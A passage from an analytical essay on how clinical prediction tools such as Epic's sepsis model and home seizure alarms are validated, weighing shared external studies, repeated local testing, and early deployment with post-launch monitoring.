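They also assume that users can't discover the problem themselves. That is true of families, who have no video-EEG at home, but only partly true of hospitals. The University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model and found the problem, but hospitals had been installing the model for about three years before the results came out.

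The best argument for a shared study may be that it costs far less than hundreds of separate ones. Suppose an independent study of Epic's current sepsis model cost $2 million, an invented figure. Split among the 731 hospitals that used version 2 in 2025, that is about $2,700 each. If every hospital instead spent $50,000 on its own check, the total would be about $37 million. A shared study also gives small hospitals the same information as large ones.

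The main difficulty with testing first is that results from one hospital may not apply to the next. Michigan and Emory needed very different alert thresholds for the same sepsis model, and an average of the two would have suited neither. Independent studies are also slow. Epic released version 2 in 2022, and the study of four health systems appeared in 2026. A rule requiring such a study first would have kept hospitals on the worse version until then.

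Supporters can answer that a study at many sites shows how much performance varies as well as the average. A hospital that knows the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, with the lower values at referral centres, can make a decent guess about how well the system will work on its own patients. Supporters still have to find someone to pay for the study. A manufacturer has little reason to fund a test that it doesn't control and that might embarrass it. Unless a regulator makes independent testing a condition of sale, the work falls to interested academic teams.

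### Repeated testing at each site

Hellmeier and colleagues think a single external study is unlikely to represent any particular hospital, because most models don't account for local staffing and procedures, which also change over time. If they are right, certifying a model in 2022 doesn't guarantee that it will work on a ward in 2026.

Their proposal starts with a model that has passed at least one external test and has regulatory certification. The hospital then tests the model on its own past records, and the manufacturer tunes it if necessary. The hospital repeats the test on a fixed schedule, after events such as a change of equipment or a safety incident, and whenever automatic checks show that the incoming data have shifted. Repeating the test can catch problems that nobody predicted, because the hospital can notice a decline without knowing its cause.

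The evidence that tuning helps is weaker than the case for testing. The four-system sepsis study didn't compare tuned and untuned copies of the same model. Sepsis Watch did well in Ohio without tuning, so the claim that no model works well at a new site is too strong.

Tuning may also teach a model the hospital's ordering habits, because sepsis labels usually depend on doctors' orders. The model's score on local data would then go up even if its warnings became less useful. Hellmeier and colleagues cite work by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, who found that a model built on hospital records can appear to perform well while doing little more than repeating what clinicians already suspect.

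Testing is hardest for small hospitals. A hospital with 2,000 stays a year and a sepsis rate of 3.3% sees about 66 cases a year. It would need about 369 cases, or more than five years of data, to estimate a sensitivity of around 60% to within five percentage points. After one year, the margin would be about 12 points either way, too wide to tell a good year from a bad one. Mass General Brigham collected thousands of cases in a few months. Hellmeier and colleagues acknowledge that rare outcomes are a problem, and that the method only works if a hospital can collect the true outcomes with reasonable effort, ideally automatically.

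Six similar small hospitals could pool their cases and have enough for a usable estimate in about a year. Pooling would hide differences between the hospitals, but one combined estimate is probably better than six that are too imprecise to use. The hospitals would also need the manufacturer's help, since they can switch a model off but can't retrain it. The manufacturer would then tune the model and often supply the tools used to evaluate the result. The proposal's ties to a software maker are relevant because repeated updates would suit such a company.

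Local validation hardly works for home devices. A child with one seizure a week provides about nine to test on in two months, and nobody records the seizures that both the parents and the device miss. The devices therefore have to be tested across many families before they go into regular home use.

According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb has suggested that Congress create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, instead of treating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated. That could work for centres with their own statisticians, but it would do little for a rural hospital that buys its software.

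### Earlier use with monitoring afterwards

Waiting for evidence can also harm patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools. Its comments concern generative AI, and it represents companies that would profit from faster access, but the point applies to any monitoring system that works.

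The trial of a warning score built on nursing notes found one fewer death for every 250 patients. If the effect is real and holds elsewhere, a hospital with 10,000 similar admissions a year would have about 40 more deaths for each year it delayed using the score. Early use also provides evidence that laboratory testing cannot, about flat batteries, ignored alerts and people who stop wearing the sensor.

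But we know about those 40 patients only because researchers ran a randomised trial first. For a system without such a trial, delay could lead to many deaths or none, and it could even help patients if the alerts would distract staff from sicker ones. Supporters of early use therefore need a reason to expect benefit before they can count the harm of waiting. TEMPO asks for such a reason but does not specify how good it has to be.

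They also assume that monitoring will catch a bad system. False alarms are easy to catch because somebody responds to each one, but missed events are much harder. Suppose a software update made a seizure alarm miss half of a child's seizures at night. The parents would get fewer alarms and might conclude that the child was improving. The company's data would show the same decline. To find the fault, somebody would have to check a random sample of nights when no alarm sounded.

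Hospital monitoring has a similar weakness, since an alert that leads to successful early treatment can be recorded as a false alarm. Performance figures collected after launch therefore can't distinguish a system that prevents sepsis from one that raises needless alarms.

A staggered launch in random order, like that of the Saudi sepsis alert, would answer much of this. Most hospital systems can't install new software everywhere on the same day, so choosing the order at random adds little work. A company in TEMPO could do the same with clinics. This approach suits only devices whose failure would do limited harm during the trial, so a seizure alarm that families rely on at night would need a proper home study first.

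The wellness exemption also allows early use, but it doesn't belong to this approach. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device reporting duties for these products, so companies needn't report injuries or malfunctions to the agency. A wristband that shows a million people the wrong blood pressure could be sold without an independent test and without any required monitoring afterward.
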